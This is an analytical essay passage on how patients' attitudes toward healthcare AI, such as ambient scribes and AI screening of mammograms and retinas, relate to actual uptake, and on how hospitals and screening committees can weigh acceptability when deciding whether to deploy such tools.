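Much research on patients' attitudes assumes that beliefs about a technology lead to an intention to use it, and that the intention leads to use. Fred Davis developed the Technology Acceptance Model in the 1980s to explain why office workers use some software and not other software. In the model, workers' beliefs about whether software is useful and easy to use shape their attitude toward it. Software that seems easy to use also seems more useful. The attitude shapes their intention to use the software, which leads to use.

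In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined this model with seven others in the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It had four main constructs, and a later version, UTAUT2, added enjoyment, price and habit. The table includes examples of questions a patient might ask herself about Eastbrook's ambient scribe.

| Construct | The belief or tendency | A patient's question about the scribe |
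|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | It will help me | Will my doctor listen better? |
| Effort expectancy | It is easy to use | Will I have to do anything? |
| Social influence | People who matter to me want me to use it | Does my doctor hope I'll say yes? |
| Facilitating conditions | I have the help and means to use it | Can someone explain it, or pause it? |
| Hedonic motivation | It is pleasant to use | Will the visit feel friendlier? |
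| Price value | It is worth what it costs | What do I give up in money or privacy? |
| Habit | I use such things without thinking | Don't I always agree to these? |

In the 2003 theory, performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence affect intention, while facilitating conditions affect use directly. Two patients with the same intention can therefore behave differently because one has more help.

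This theory fits the scribe fairly well, since a patient can accept or refuse it, but it doesn't fit the scan reader, because the radiologist is the one who uses it. If researchers asked Ruth whether she intends to "use" the scan reader, she could only say whether she would come for a scan, and she would come because of her cough.

### Why attitude and intention look so closely linked

Researchers often measure attitude and intention in the same questionnaire and find a strong correlation between them. Part of the correlation comes from errors that affect both answers, as when a patient agrees with every statement or gives low ratings because of a bad mood. People also like to be consistent, so someone who has just praised an AI scribe is unlikely to say on the next line that she would refuse it.

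A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose attitude and intention each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation, *r*, of 0.30. If mood and the habit of agreeing add the same error to both answers, with a variance *v* of 0.5, the correlation in the survey will be:

$$r_{\text{survey}}=\frac{r+v}{1+v}=\frac{0.3+0.5}{1+0.5}\approx 0.53$$

Suppose the researchers instead take the outcome from hospital records, and its true correlation with attitude is also 0.30. The error affects only the attitude score, so it lowers the observed correlation to 0.3 ÷ √1.5, or about 0.24. The same true relationship looks more than twice as strong when both measurements come from the questionnaire.

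The link weakens again between intention and use. If attitude affects use only through intention, and the attitude–intention and intention–use correlations are both 0.5, then attitude and use correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Attitude would then account for about 6% of the variation in use.

Circumstances are the main reason people don't do what they intended. Ruth may plan to ask for a radiologist, but nobody may offer her the choice, or asking may delay a result she badly wants. Conversely, a man who meant to agree to an AI scribe may change his mind when his doctor asks how much he drinks.

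### What 61 studies of acceptance measured

*Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 studies from 19 countries. Twenty were qualitative, mostly interviews, 35 were quantitative, and six used both approaches. The quantitative studies mainly used questionnaires, and only one adapted UTAUT2. The reviewers used UTAUT2 to sort the findings of all 61 studies.

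The reviewers define acceptance as readiness and motivation to use a technology, which is a state of mind rather than a behaviour. They give no count of studies that measured behaviour. Judging by the aims they list, none of the 61 studies clearly set out to record how many patients took up or refused an AI tool in their own care. A few studied people who had used a real system, such as 329 users of an online symptom checker and 12 stroke patients who had trained with a walking robot. The symptom checker users had already decided to try it, so they could reveal little about why others do not.

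This may be partly because Shi and colleagues excluded studies that only tested whether AI was effective. Researchers who record whether patients turn up for an examination often do so in trials of effectiveness.

The review is more useful as a guide to what patients talk about than to what makes them accept AI. Belief that AI works well encouraged acceptance in 31 studies, while prejudice and misconceptions discouraged it in 28. Less contact with clinicians was a barrier in 26 studies, weak privacy protection in 22, complicated technology in 17 and cost in 14. Shi and colleagues call performance expectancy and effort expectancy the "primary determinants" of acceptance because studies mentioned them most often, but how often a factor is mentioned doesn't show how strongly it affects patients. Cost may stop more patients than reduced contact with clinicians does, even though fewer studies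 reported it.

The review also proposes 40 ways to increase acceptance, including leaflets, demonstrations and recommendations from doctors. Shi and colleagues derived them from theory and acknowledge that nobody has tested them as a set of remedies. Eastbrook could try a leaflet, but it would have to count refusals before and after to learn whether the leaflet changed what patients do as well as how they answer a form.

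### Paying for AI to check a mammogram

*Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography* describes ten clinical practices in the United States that gave 747,604 women the option to pay for an extra check of their mammograms over 12 months. AI software examined the images of those who paid, and in some cases another radiologist reviewed them too. About 172,000 women, or 23%, enrolled.

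In Dallas, 71.0% of women preferred AI as a second reader, but nobody asked them to pay for it. Neither the researchers' abstract nor the press release about the programme gives the price, so it is impossible to judge how much the fee deterred people. A woman who declined may have distrusted the software, been short of money, or thought that her doctor's reading was enough. Few people pay for something they object to, so the 23% who paid are better treated as a rough minimum for the share who would have accepted the same check for free. The practices could have estimated the effect of the fee by waiving it for a random tenth of the women.

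Some women who enrolled may have paid mainly for a specialist's review rather than for the AI. *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, explains that a breast specialist gave a further review when the software and the first radiologist disagreed. Everyone who declined still had a radiologist's reading, so enrollment doesn't measure how many women would let AI work alone.

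Enrolment reached 33% in the final month. If it had risen in a straight line, with equal numbers of women each month, it would have started at about 13%. Most women have a screening mammogram at most once a year, so the later months largely brought different women, and the rise need not mean that enthusiasm grew. Staff may also have become better at explaining the offer, or practices with keener patients may have joined later.

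Women at higher risk of breast cancer enrolled in the programme more often. Radiologists found cancer in 5.95 of every 1,000 enrolled women, 43% more than the 4.15 per 1,000 among other women. According to RSNA, the researchers attributed 21 percentage points of this difference to the programme and 22 to the higher risk of the women who chose it. A woman whose mother had breast cancer may pay for any extra check, whatever her opinion of the software. If Eastbrook sold a similar service, Ruth might well buy it despite her unease.

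The first and senior authors, Bryan Haslam and Gregory Sorensen, work for DeepHealth, which develops AI for radiology and gains if clinics believe that patients will pay. This is a reason to check the emphasis of their claims, though not to doubt the enrolment count. The press release opens with "more than a third of women", which matches a later enrolment rate of 36% rather than the 23% for the year it describes. Sorensen concludes that many women are "eager" to use AI. That is fair for the 172,000 who enrolled, but more than three times as many declined.

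### Norwegian answers and a Swedish trial

Breast screening also allows a comparison between willingness to join a study of AI and actual participation. Holen, Martiniussen and colleagues invited 84,543 women in Norway's national screening programme to answer an anonymous survey in late 2022 (*Women's attitudes and perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, 2024). Of the 8,355 who replied, 64.0% were willing to join a study in which AI supports the radiologists' decisions, and 54.9% were willing to join one in which AI sorts the mammograms by risk.

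Only about one woman in ten replied. Respondents with extensive knowledge of AI had 5.1 times the odds of being willing to join a decision-support study. If women with that knowledge were also more likely to reply, the 64.0% figure is too high for Norwegian women in general.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report on the first 80,000 women enrolled in a similar Swedish trial. Of the 80,160 women who came for screening at four sites between April 2021 and July 2022, 127 opted out, or about one in 630. For half of those who took part, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

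Norway's 54.9% counts women who said they were willing, whereas Sweden's 99.8% counts women who did not object, so the difference does not mean that almost half of the women changed their minds when the offer became real. Swedish women learned about the trial from their invitation letter and a text message with a link to a website. They took part unless they objected at the visit, and the ethics authority had waived written consent. The trial therefore counted silence as participation, as an opt-out would with Eastbrook's letter about the scribe.

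The opt-out rate also covers only women who attended screening. A woman who skipped screening because she disliked the idea of AI would be missing from both the 127 and the 80,160. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to compare attendance at the trial's clinics with attendance at similar clinics outside the trial.

A trial in Norway will soon provide a fairer test of whether attitudes predict use. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes the trial, which has been recruiting women from the same national programme since November 2024. Women must sign a consent form when they attend, and the larger of the trial's two parts aims for about 140,000 participants. The relevant survey figure is 54.9%, because software determines whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. If that share of women signed, staff would have to ask about 255,000 to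 reach the target.

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health has not given a participation rate on its project page. When it does, the rate will show how many women agree when they have to opt in, although some will refuse because they dislike research or don't want to share their data. The software also analyses the comparison group's mammograms, but its results for that group stay hidden until data collection ends. A Norwegian woman who wants no AI used on her mammograms must therefore decline the trial, while in Sweden half of the participants had no AI reading.

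The Swedish result is a reason for caution when using choice experiments to predict use. The 42% of Australians whom Pearce and colleagues classed as strongly against AI in breast screening were choosing between two hypothetical programmes. A woman at a clinic usually has only one programme available and has already made time for her mammogram. Her objection to AI may be sincere but weaker than her wish to get the examination over with.

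### How many patients refuse a scribe

Refusals are also rare for ambient scribes. Lawrence and colleagues cite a rate below 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system that tells patients when a scribe is in use. Yet 18.4% of the New York patients did not agree to the brief consent text, which they could decline in an app without disappointing their doctor.

Some patients accept AI scribes despite feeling uneasy about them. Between October 2023 and December 2024, Kaiser Permanente doctors in Northern California used scribes in 2,576,627 patient encounters. In a survey of 118 patients who had gone ahead with such visits, two-thirds were comfortable with the technology, 26% were neutral and 8% felt some discomfort. If the refusal and discomfort rates both held for 1,000 patients, fewer than five would refuse and about 80 would be recorded while feeling uneasy.

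The 8% is only nine or ten people, so the true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%. Even at the lower end, several uneasy patients would go along with the scribe for each one who refused.

Small studies can make refusal look even rarer. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative care, reports that two resident doctors asked for consent 21 times and obtained it every time. But if 13% of patients would refuse, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of no refusals in 21 requests.

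Like the clinicians in New York, some physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study based on observations and interviews, did not introduce the scribe in certain encounters. This can keep the refusal rate low. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, doesn't mention the scribe to ten who she thinks would object, and gets one refusal from the other 90. Her refusal rate is 1.1%, but if eight of the ten would have refused, the rate among all 100 patients would have been 9%.

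Initial agreement can also hide later objections. The same study describes patients who ask for the scribe to be switched off during the visit, or who hesitate before talking about mental or sexual health. A clinic that records only the first answer would count all of them as having accepted the scribe.

None of this means that attitudes have no influence on refusal. Kaiser Permanente's refusal rate and its survey of comfort describe groups, and neither shows whether the uneasy patients were the likeliest to refuse. Eastbrook could find out by asking patients about their comfort before the visit, with their permission to link the answers to what they do. Suppose it gets these results for the scribe:

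| Answer before the visit | Patients | Refuse the scribe | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable or slightly uncomfortable | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Any other answer | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |

Uncomfortable patients would be 12 times as likely to refuse, so the question would predict refusal quite well in relative terms. But 46 of the 50 uncomfortable patients would still go ahead, so anyone who expected all 50 to refuse would be badly wrong.

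### When the examination is in the same building

Trials of eye screening show how much patients' behaviour can change without a change in their attitudes. Diabetes can damage the retina, so patients need regular examinations to catch the damage early. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to two groups. One group could have an autonomous AI examination during their visit to the diabetes clinic, in which an operator photographed their eyes and the software gave an immediate diagnosis. The other group received a referral to an eye care provider and an explanation of why the examination mattered.

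All 81 patients in the AI group completed the examination. In the other group, 18 of 82 (22%) completed it within six months. Random assignment should have made the groups similar in how they felt about AI, doctors and eye examinations, so attitudes cannot explain the gap of 78 percentage points. The AI examination required no second appointment or extra journey. In UTAUT terms, the difference came from facilitating conditions.

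Only six of the 170 eligible patients the researchers approached declined to join the trial, and they may not have objected to the AI. Afterwards, 85% of the AI group said they were likely to choose an AI examination next time, and 57% said they were likely to choose an eye care provider. Patients could give both answers. Some had encountered the AI in an earlier study, which may have made them more willing. One of the researchers was affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software.

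The trial also recorded whether patients acted on a bad result. Of the 25 whom the AI diagnosed with eye disease, 16 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but the comparison is unfair because the 25 had just learned that something might be wrong, while the other group had received a routine referral. To judge whether people follow a diagnosis from AI as readily as one from a doctor, researchers need to compare patients who receive the same bad news from one or the other.

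A trial in Rwanda came closer to testing whether attitudes predict use. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes how researchers screened 827 people with diabetes and randomised the 275 whose images the AI had flagged for referral. The two groups differed partly in how soon they got a result. One group heard the AI's result at once, and the other waited until a person had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second.

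People in experiments were less willing to follow advice labelled as coming from AI. The Rwandan patients, however, followed the AI's advice more often than the human graders', probably because it came while they were still in the clinic. Because the source and the timing changed together, the trial can't show how patients would have responded to equally fast advice from a human. The difference was also barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). Nearly half of the patients with an immediate result did not attend, which could reflect distrust, travel costs or a day's lost wages.

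*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening. If 30 of 100 patients would normally take up a referral, this implies that about 57 would after AI-assisted screening. The plausible range is wide, from 35 to 91, because results varied greatly between studies.

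The largest effects came from places that stopped referring everyone and referred only patients with signs of disease. Patients have more reason to attend when a referral means the screening found something. Four of the six studies also used the immediate result to encourage patients to seek care. So higher attendance after AI screening does not show that patients have come to trust AI.

### How visits with a scribe feel to patients

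Patients' experience of a visit could affect whether they accept an AI scribe again. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) compared outpatient visits with and without a scribe at Emory, an academic health system in Atlanta. It analyzed surveys returned by 8,120 patients between February and April 2025. The survey asked about the provider's communication and attention, the time they spent together, the interaction overall, the patient's understanding of the health information, and the summary after the visit.

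Patients whose provider used a scribe were slightly more satisfied with the time they had together (odds ratio 1.13). If 70% of patients gave the top rating when their provider didn't use a scribe, about 72.5% would give it when their provider did. The researchers detected no difference in the other five areas.

Even the small improvement may be due to chance. If a scribe made no difference, six independent comparisons would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one *p* value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The *p* value for time was 0.033. Patel and colleagues also describe this finding inconsistently, first as satisfaction with time and later as perceived attention, which was a separate question.

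The lack of detectable harm is more informative. Seventy per cent of the orthopaedic patients in Los Angeles feared that AI would damage their relationship with the surgeon, but these ratings showed no sign of such damage. A scribe is a mild test of that fear, though, because the doctor stays in the room and may look at the patient more.

Patel and colleagues did not assign scribes at random, so providers who used them may have differed from those who did not. Any patients who refused a scribe would also have had a visit without one. The survey measured satisfaction with the visit, not with the recording, so a patient could give her doctor the top score for attention and still wish she had not been recorded.

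### Five ways attitudes can matter

Patients can act on their attitudes in ways other than refusal, and a refusal rate doesn't measure these. Eastbrook could almost ignore unease if it led only to refusals.

Patients who object to a provider's use of AI can choose another provider. In the COMFORT survey, 28.6% of respondents preferred facilities without AI, and in an experiment people were less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used it. Both results are stated preferences, so to measure the actual effect, Eastbrook would have to compare how many patients leave clinics that introduce the scribe with how many leave similar clinics that have not yet done so. Where the next hospital is two hours away, Eastbrook would probably lose few patients even if they strongly objected.

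Patients can also stay but say less, as many in New York expected to do on sensitive subjects. This may be the most harmful response to a scribe, because the visit looks normal. The Emory survey could not detect it, since a patient who doesn't mention her drug use can still be satisfied with how the doctor communicated.

Attitudes may also influence whether patients follow advice. The eye trials measured this most directly by recording who kept the appointment. Their results suggest that speed and convenience have a large effect, but do not rule out distrust among those who did not attend. If Eastbrook's software marks a spot on Ruth's scan and she doubts the finding, she might put off the follow-up scan, although a call from the radiologist could persuade her to have it.

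If Eastbrook doesn't tell patients about its scan reader, they cannot refuse it or look for a hospital without one. Many Americans in the Pew survey did not know whether a provider had used AI in their care. A refusal rate of zero at a hospital that doesn't tell patients is therefore not evidence of acceptance. Saying nothing is less effective at preventing the other responses, because a patient who only suspects that software is listening, or that it produced her diagnosis, may still withhold information or ignore the advice.

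Political and legal pressure can arise without individual refusals. Patients who have never turned down a scribe can still complain, sue or vote for stricter rules, and so can people who are not patients. A fall in openness to AI, like the one in the Ohio State polls, might leave refusal rates unchanged and still persuade legislators to require consent. Legislators may wait until many voters are unhappy, but a single patient can start a lawsuit. Concealment makes political and legal pressure more likely, because patients who learn about the software from a newspaper have a grievance about not being told as well as about the AI.

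## Using acceptability to decide on deployment

Patients who dislike an AI tool may leave, withhold information or sue, even if very few refuse it. Eastbrook's managers therefore have reason to consider patients' attitudes before signing the contracts, but they still have to decide how much those attitudes should count relative to accuracy and cost. Public screening programmes have faced this problem for decades because they invite people who feel well and can choose not to attend.

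### Acceptability as a formal criterion

In 1968 Wilson and Jungner drew up ten principles for the World Health Organization on when to screen a population for a disease. One principle, as worded in Primary Care Notebook's *Criteria for screening*, is that the test "should be acceptable to the population". Patient.info's *Screening programmes in the UK* traces the current British criteria back to this list.

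The UK National Screening Committee uses the 20 criteria in its *Criteria for a population screening programme* when it advises ministers and the National Health Service (NHS). Criterion 6 is that the test should be "acceptable to the target population", and it covers everything "from sample collection to delivery of results". Criterion 12 calls for evidence that the complete programme, including diagnosis and treatment, is "clinically, socially and ethically acceptable to health professionals and the public".

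Neither criterion specifies what counts as evidence of acceptability or what minimum share of people must approve. A survey, a set of interviews or a high attendance rate might each qualify. Criterion 11, by contrast, calls for high-quality randomised trials showing that the programme reduces deaths or illness. A reviewer can therefore spot missing evidence on effectiveness much more easily than missing evidence on acceptability.

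Panels that write clinical guidelines often use GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence and turning it into recommendations. Its Evidence to Decision frameworks cover whether an option is acceptable to the main groups it affects, as well as its benefits, harms, costs and fairness. Panels can judge acceptability using research or their own judgement, and they can answer that it varies. In its evidence standards for digital health products, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, asks companies to show that intended users took part in designing, developing or testing the product. This shows that some users were involved, but a product could meet the standard even if most other patients disliked it.

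### What the screening committee did with AI

Diabetic eye screening shows how the British criteria work in practice. The NHS invites people with diabetes to have their eyes photographed every one or two years, and trained staff called graders examine the images. Scotland has used automated grading since 2011. In 2019 the committee received a proposal to replace the first human grader in England with AI.

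Zhelev, Peters and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence for the committee in *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*. They treated criterion 12 as a question about social and ethical implications and concluded that the evidence on it needed further assessment. In *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025) then set out what the committee would look for. They wanted researchers to assess acceptability and uptake, including differences between groups of patients.

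The next review, the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), covered accuracy, clinical impact and value for money, but had no separate question about acceptability. Some of the AI systems met the accuracy criteria, but the evidence on impact and cost fell short. The review excluded qualitative studies such as interviews, which is reasonable when assessing how much disease a system finds, but interviews would have been relevant to a question about acceptability. Its closest evidence on acceptability was four studies from Spain and the United States that recorded behaviour, such as how many people had the eye test or kept a follow-up appointment.

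The reviewers recommend testing suitable systems in the NHS while evaluating their acceptability to patients and clinicians. *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, by Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2022), had also left out acceptability and found too little good evidence on accuracy to recommend AI.

This order makes some sense, since nobody needs to know whether patients would accept a test that doesn't work. But some design decisions come early. Under the English proposal, a human would check only a random tenth of the images that the AI classed as free of disease. Patients might feel quite differently if a human checked half or all of them, and researchers could ask about this before a trial fixes the number.

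As of May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading. It invited organisations and the public to comment on the new review until 3 August (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A consultation can reveal objections the reviewers overlooked, but it can't establish how many patients share them.

### A survey before the scribe arrived

UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, was already planning to introduce an ambient scribe when it surveyed its patients, so the survey could influence how it introduced the scribe but probably not whether it did. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues report in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* that, of the 9,171 primary care patients they emailed in early 2024, 1,893 (about a fifth) completed the survey. Of these, 48% expected the scribe to improve their visit, 33% were neutral and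 19% expected it to make the visit worse.

About 87% of the respondents were over 50, compared with roughly 45% of all the clinics' patients. This made the scribe look a little more popular than it was, because 18% of the older respondents were negative, compared with 24% of the younger ones. Weighting the two figures to match the clinics' age mix raises the negative share from 19% to about 22%. Weighting can't correct for the absence of patients who don't read English, because the email went out only in English.

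The survey changed how UC Davis Health introduced the scribe. Its page *Exploring how patients feel about AI transcription* links patients' worries about security to the choice of supplier and the terms on servers and data deletion. Among respondents, 57% wanted to hear about the scribe in conversation, and 43% wanted to know when they made the appointment. UC Davis now informs patients at several points and prioritizes conversation. It also briefed clinicians on security and data retention so they could answer questions.

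Accuracy was the most common concern, raised in 39% of the comments about worries, and UC Davis had less to offer on it. Its answer is that doctors check every note and patients can suggest corrections. But nearly everyone who received the email had already read that a doctor would review the notes, and many were worried anyway. Figures on how many mistakes remain after the doctor's check would address the concern more directly.

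Leiserowitz and colleagues suggest that the negative answers may reflect anxiety that education and experience could readily relieve. This is still a guess, because neither they nor UC Davis reports what patients thought once the scribe was in use. It also fits some objections better than others, since a patient who fears that hackers will steal the recording does not necessarily lack information.

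### Interviews during a trial

Patients in the WISDOM trial gave their opinions after using the AI. The trial randomly assigned 120 heart surgery patients at two English hospitals to usual care alone or usual care plus digital wound monitoring. For 30 days after surgery, patients in the monitoring group received a weekly text message asking for photographs of their wound. AI moved worrying images to the front of the queue, and healthcare workers reviewed every image and replied. *Exploring patient and NHS staff acceptability of artificial intelligence-supported surgical wound monitoring* reports interviews with 12 patients from the monitoring group and eight from the usual care group.

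Most of the patients liked the idea, and several in the usual-care group were disappointed to have missed out. Patients also raised two problems that a comfort score would not have revealed, and both were specific enough to act on. First, two patients could not tell who had answered them. One was told that his wound was healing well, but the reply came so quickly that he wondered whether a person had looked at it. The researchers recommend that a clinician sign each reply. Second, two other patients wanted a surgeon to see the wound in person at least once, and the researchers recommend keeping the usual appointments.

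The interviews are weaker evidence that the system is acceptable to patients in general. Everyone interviewed had agreed to join a trial of AI, and some may have known the research nurses who interviewed them. Eighteen of the 20 patients were men and none were Black, although some staff doubted whether the system could judge wounds on darker skin. The paper concludes that patients and staff responded positively on all seven constructs of Sekhon and colleagues' framework, but only staff provided its findings on ethicality, which is how well the system fits a person's values.

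### Acceptable but ineffective

Wood and colleagues interviewed 12 NHS patients about AI appointment reminders as part of a larger evaluation, which also tested whether the software worked. The software accurately predicted who would miss an appointment, and it was safe and "mostly acceptable to patients". Yet it did not detectably reduce missed appointments in three specialties at two NHS trusts, and patients were no more satisfied with how the hospital managed their appointments. Leaving a message or sending an extra text to patients likely to miss an appointment did not help. Speaking to them had more encouraging results, but the sample was very small.

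A hospital that bought this software because patients accepted it would have gained no measurable benefit. One staff member thought the software would be worth having only if missed appointments fell by at least 10%. Patients could not have told whether that had happened, because each sees only their own reminders.

However, the interviews suggested why the software might have failed. Nine of the 12 patients had concerns about ease of use. Several were frustrated that they could not cancel or change an appointment through the system, and one pointed out that people who can't get through to rearrange an appointment are more likely to miss it. The trial included eye patients, but one with restricted vision could not use the system online. Fixing these faults could make the software both more effective and more acceptable to patients.

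### Four decision rules

None of the three papers names a result that would have stopped the project. Suppose Eastbrook wants a rule before it introduces the scribe, and surveys 1,000 patients. Of the 800 who speak English with their doctor, 85% are comfortable. Of the 200 who need an interpreter, 40% are. The overall figure is

$$\frac{800\times 0.85+200\times 0.40}{1000}=\frac{680+80}{1000}=76\%$$

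The same answers lead to different decisions under different rules. Eastbrook set its own minimums, shown in the table, because there is no agreed cut-off for such scores.

| Rule | Decision about the scribe |
|---|---|
| At least 70% comfortable overall | Introduce it for everyone |
| At least 60% comfortable in every group | Do not introduce it |
| Treat a low score as a reason to redesign | Keep it out of interpreted visits until the cause is clear |
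| Let each patient choose | Introduce it, and type the notes for anyone who prefers that |

A minimum average gives small groups almost no protection. With 680 comfortable English speakers, Eastbrook would reach 70% even if only 20 of the 200 other patients were comfortable. The average also depends on the size of each group. If 50 of the 1,000 patients needed an interpreter, rather than 200, the overall score would rise to about 83% even if the level of comfort with the scribe within each group stayed the same.

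A minimum for every group prevents this, but a group can fall below the minimum by chance. Suppose Eastbrook divides some of its respondents into ten groups of 25, and 70% of the patients each group represents are comfortable. The chance that at least one group will score below 60% is still about 64%. The managers would need larger groups, or a second survey of any group that fails. Chance can't explain the result for the patients with interpreters, because the margin of error for 200 people is about seven points. Even so, a strict group minimum would deny the scribe to 680 patients who are comfortable with it to protect others who could decline it.

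Redesign starts with the reasons for the low score. If patients with interpreters fear that the software will garble a conversation in two languages, Eastbrook can compare the error rate in their notes with the rate in other patients' notes. A higher rate would mean that the survey had uncovered a safety problem, and doctors should type the notes for those visits until the supplier fixes it. If the rates are the same, the hospital can tell patients so and ask again. This rule sets no limit on repeat surveys, so managers who want the scribe could respond to each low score with another leaflet. They should decide beforehand what they will do if the second score is also low.

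If patients can each decide whether to use an AI tool, a majority doesn't need to favor it. Even if only 40% of all patients liked the scribe, they could have it. But choice requires an alternative, which is easy to provide for a scribe and impossible for software that allocates beds, since one patient's bed affects everyone else's. Choice also relies on patients to speak up, and at Kaiser Permanente far more patients were uneasy about a scribe than refused one. Offering a choice doesn't excuse a known fault, such as extra mistakes in interpreted visits.

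Which rule suits a tool depends on whether patients can refuse it. For the scribe, Eastbrook could offer patients a choice and treat a low score in any group as a reason to investigate. The group minimum deserves more weight for AI that patients can't refuse, because those who object have no other protection.

### Accepted and ethically acceptable

All four rules face the objection that popularity does not make a tool safe or ethical. A tool that does harm, or works less well for some people than for others, may be ethically unacceptable even if patients accept it. Criterion 12 conflates acceptance with ethical acceptability, since its test is whether a programme is ethically acceptable *to* health professionals and the public. This wording may be meant to stop experts from deciding ethical questions alone, but the public can also be wrong about ethics, especially when it lacks the facts.

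The largest study in the eye screening review tested eight AI systems on 202,886 screening visits in London. Only three were about as good as human graders at finding disease that needed referral, including across age and ethnic groups. Patients could not tell which system had examined their photographs, and a survey about "AI grading" would produce the same score for all eight.

Managers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a helpful tool because patients are uncomfortable with it. Suppose Eastbrook's tests show that the scan reader would find 12 extra lung cancers a year, but only 55% of patients are comfortable with it and the managers have set a minimum of 60%. If they kept to that minimum, those 12 cancers would be diagnosed later.

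Defenders of acceptability criteria can reply that acceptability is only one of several requirements, as it is in the British list. A popular but inaccurate AI would fail that list's criterion 4, which requires a safe and validated test, or criterion 13, which requires the benefits to outweigh the harms.

Treating acceptability as one necessary test among several deals with the popular but dangerous tool, but it worsens the problem of rejecting useful tools that patients dislike. A tool that fails a necessary test is rejected however well it does on the others, so the 12 patients with undiagnosed cancer would be no better off. Hospitals also don't treat all discomfort as a reason to act. Eastbrook would not dismiss a good radiologist because some patients disliked her accent. Unease about software differs from prejudice against a person, but in both cases the hospital has to ask what the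 discomfort is about.

The case for a strict requirement is strongest when discomfort keeps people away. In 2020–21, 67.9% of the people offered diabetic eye screening in England took it up. Suppose human graders find 90% of the serious disease among those who attend, and a new AI system would find 95%. The share of all serious disease that the programme finds is attendance multiplied by detection, so the AI programme does better only if attendance stays above

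$$67.9\%\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx 64.3\%$$

A fall in attendance of less than four points would cancel the gain, assuming that the people who stay away are as likely to have the disease as those who come. In this case the hospital can measure the effect of discomfort in the same units as the AI's benefit. So far there is little sign of such a fall, but few studies have looked for one.

When patients keep attending, a less rigid requirement is easier to defend. Eastbrook would have to ask a representative group of patients and respond to each serious objection by changing the plan, showing that the objection is mistaken, or explaining why the benefit outweighs it. The managers would have to act on a low score, but it would not automatically stop the purchase, as it would if acceptability were strictly necessary. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC ethical framework for screening*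 (2021) similarly sets out four equally important principles that can conflict and need balancing.

However, the managers would be judging objections to their own plan, and could easily persuade themselves that every complaint was a misunderstanding. Patients and clinicians with no stake in the purchase should therefore decide whether the hospital has answered an objection, and they should be able to send the plan back.

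### Removing the reward for telling patients less

If a hospital bases its decision to deploy a tool on a comfort score, the people who want the tool have a reason to tell patients less about it. In the New York study, the share of patients who agreed to a scribe fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when they read a fuller description. If Eastbrook's minimum were 70%, a manager could reach it by giving patients the shorter description.

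This can happen without anyone intending to mislead patients. Leiserowitz and colleagues quote a description from their survey that calls the scribe "a tool" and does not use the term "AI". It includes two reassuring facts, that physicians would review the notes and that patients would know about the device, but nothing about errors or where the recordings go. The researchers had a good reason to keep it simple, since they wanted people with limited reading skills to be able to follow it, and they acknowledge that some patients may have wanted more detail.

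The British criteria treat information as a separate duty. Criterion 19 requires screening programmes to give people evidence-based information about the purpose and possible consequences of screening so that they can make an informed choice, and a programme's popularity doesn't make up for failing to do this.

Eastbrook could apply the same principle by fixing the description before anyone sees a score. A panel that includes patients who oppose the scribe would list the facts every respondent must receive, such as how often the drafts contain mistakes, who can use the recordings and what happens if a patient refuses. The hospital would count only the answers people gave after reading those facts, and it would publish the text next to the result. If 76% were comfortable after a short description and 64% after the full one, the managers would have to use the 64%.

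They could still raise the score, but only by changing the facts, for example by negotiating a ban on using recordings to train software and then surveying patients again with the new terms in the text. A month after introducing the scribe, Eastbrook could also ask a random sample of patients whether they had since learned anything the hospital should have told them at the start. If many gave the same answer, the panel would add it to the required facts, and the old score would no longer count.
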